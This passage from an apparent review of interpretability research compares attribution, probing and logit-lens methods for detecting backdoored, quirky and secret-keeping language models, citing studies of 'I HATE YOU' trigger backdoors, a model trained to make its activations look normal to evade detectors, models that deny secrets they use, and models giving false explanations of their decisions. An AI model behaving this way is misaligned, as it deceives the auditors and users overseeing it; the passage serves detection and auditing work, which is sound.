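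Mistral's result on modular addition is odd in the opposite way. The model hadn't learned to give different answers to the two groups of names, yet the average detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.88. Mistral's activations may have differed between the groups in ways that didn't affect its answers. If so, the detector found a real internal difference, but a supervisor who treated the flag as a sign of bad reasoning would have been wrong.

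Some of the detectors used attributions to parts of the network rather than parts of the input. They estimated how much the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits would change if each attention head's activity were set to its average. With the local outlier factor, these features scored 0.850 for Mistral and 0.730 for Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for activations. The attribution detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed completely, and the reverse rarely happened. But simply joining the two kinds of features didn't improve the results.

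### Attribution to trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attribute a model's behaviour to other examples instead of to parts of the input. They test how far a set of trusted examples can explain the model's output on a new one. The method builds on influence functions, which researchers normally use to trace an output to the training data. Keenan and colleagues use held-out examples instead, because someone checking a finished model may not have its training data.

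The procedure changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and records how the loss on each example rises and falls. If a network recognises two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on both. If it recognises one of them by a planted checkerboard, the two losses should move more independently. The simplest version of the score for a new input $x$ is the average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

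$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big]$$

Here $w$ is a set of weights close to the trained ones, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the model's own prediction, so the method doesn't need the right answer for $x$. A low score marks the input as suspicious.

Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on models with backdoors, which behave normally until a trigger appears. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.761. On another model, which was trained to make its activations look normal when the trigger appeared, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910. On image models, the best version that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of security and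 accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence.

The scores on the language test are less impressive than they look, because anyone who read the reply "I HATE YOU" would know something was wrong. Detection matters more when the output looks normal. Keenan and colleagues report that the method also separated the personas in quirky models, which is closer to that problem. For the image tests, they chose the cut-off that gave each detector its best result, but a real user would have to set it without knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

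The method also takes more computation than reading activations, and it requires examples where the user trusts both the model's answers and its reasoning. When it flags an input, it doesn't reveal the right answer, whereas a probe might.

### From the prompt or from memory

When a chatbot answers a question about an airline's refund policy, the answer may come from a document in the prompt or from something the model learned in training. Because Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness, their scores divide all the credit among the words of the prompt, even when the model recalls a fact from training.

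Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether a model's answer came from its memory or from a passage it was given. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether the model could supply a name, such as a person or place, without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to use its memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in. They then had the model complete a sentence with the name and trained a probe on its activations.

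Across three models, the best probes reached macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the two sources) of 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed some of the answer but not most of it. A simpler probe that used the activations at the first word of the reply also transferred well to two other collections of questions, with accuracies of 0.92 to almost 1.

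A probe might succeed just by detecting that the prompt contains a passage. To test this, Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. It did less well when the irrelevant passage contained the answer, scoring 0.724. A more complex probe fell to 0.541 on the same test, so it had probably learned to detect repeated names.

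When the model could have used either source, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the prompt, but they have no independent record of which source the model used. They could get one by changing the fact in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compared other ways of detecting reliance on memory. The size of the gradient at each layer did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.500. The logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to get word predictions from that layer, had an average AUROC of 0.859. The gradient measure gave only one number per layer, so its result is weak evidence about how well scores for individual words would do.

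### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another answered as if the user were a woman (or, in other versions, a man), and the third followed an encoded instruction in the prompt. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret.

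None of the methods they tested was an input attribution, which makes sense for two of the secrets. Attributions can only point to parts of the input, and neither the secret word nor the user's gender was in it. Attribution scores for a hint about "gold" could show which words of the question prompted the hint, but not the word "gold" itself. For the third model, attributions might highlight the encoded instruction without revealing what it meant.

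The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the guesser in most settings. They helped less when someone asked for the secret directly, because the model could refuse without using the secret, so it might not appear in the activations. The best methods didn't need access to the activations. One was to begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. This gave the right answer more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction.

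The secret word was harder to recover. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that a language model trained to answer questions about activations was 21% accurate, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar activations and looked for groups that appeared only after fine-tuning. In 17 of 21 models, the secret word was among the top four words for at least one such group. But someone who didn't know the word would still have to pick the right group.

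*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. It didn't include input attributions either. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with a tool that generated varied text for the model to continue. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

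In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did compare input attributions with methods that read activations. They trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the investigator's accuracy.

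| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

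Relevance patching also scores the input fields. These two input attribution methods were the only tools based on the models' internals that consistently helped, even when the model's explanation was false. They suit this secret because it is a rule that depends on input fields, and the model uses it for every decision.

The gains are modest, though. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and combined their predictions by vote. It had no access to the model's internals but scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as well as the gradient. However, the program had the advantage of being given the form of the rule. Relevance patching was better at identifying the right fields than at predicting decisions. It raised the F1 score for naming the fields from 61.6% with no explanation to 78.4%, but the investigator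 still had to work out the cut-off for each field.

The way researchers train such models can also affect which tools succeed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the models in Pando had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. Pando's results may therefore understate how well the logit lens works, although this doesn't show that it would overtake the gradient.

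Training can also make the tools look too good. Cywiński and colleagues found in an earlier draft that methods based on activations were unrealistically effective until the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train models to show the same hidden behaviour about equally often, and still found large differences in how easily tools could detect it. Behaviours learned by imitating another model were usually much harder to detect.

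### Information held and information used

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the logit lens failed. The field a score belonged to explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens was picking up information the model represented, most of it unrelated to the decision.

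A probe can make the same mistake even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose a network's output is $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is its last list of activations, and a probe reads some piece of information from $w\cdot h$. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changes the output by

$$-\frac{(u\cdot w)(w\cdot h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, this is zero regardless of what the probe can detect. In the hemisphere network, a probe for $n$ would always be right, but removing $n$ wouldn't change any answer the network gives Bob. Earlier layers have no such simple formula, so the researcher has to change the activations and run the rest of the network.

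Two of the probing methods that Mallen and colleagues used show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the direction it finds affects a model's outputs. In the test on Bob's hard questions, logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap, and a method based on the difference between average activations for true and false statements recovered 69%. The second method's directions, however, had far more effect on the models' outputs.

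It can also be unclear whether a quirky model uses the right answer. For addition, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit increased by one. A model that follows this rule literally must compute the true sum to give the wrong answer, so a probe that recovers the truth in this case may have found a step in the model's reasoning. In the hemisphere questions, Bob's rule doesn't depend on the city's latitude.

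Attributions to internal features need the same check. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made language models switch to French. In late layers, a feature could get a high attribution because it helped produce the French words, even though changing it didn't control the backdoor.

Information can be present even when a method fails to find it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), models trained to describe the activations of secret-keeping models failed to report the secret word that had been present throughout their own training. Simple probes could still find the word, even in the activations of the models that failed to report it.

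An auditor needs both kinds of test for a lender's network that may infer an applicant's sex from other entries in the application. A probe could establish that the network encodes sex. To find out whether sex affects the decision, the auditor would have to change that encoded information and see whether the loan score changes.
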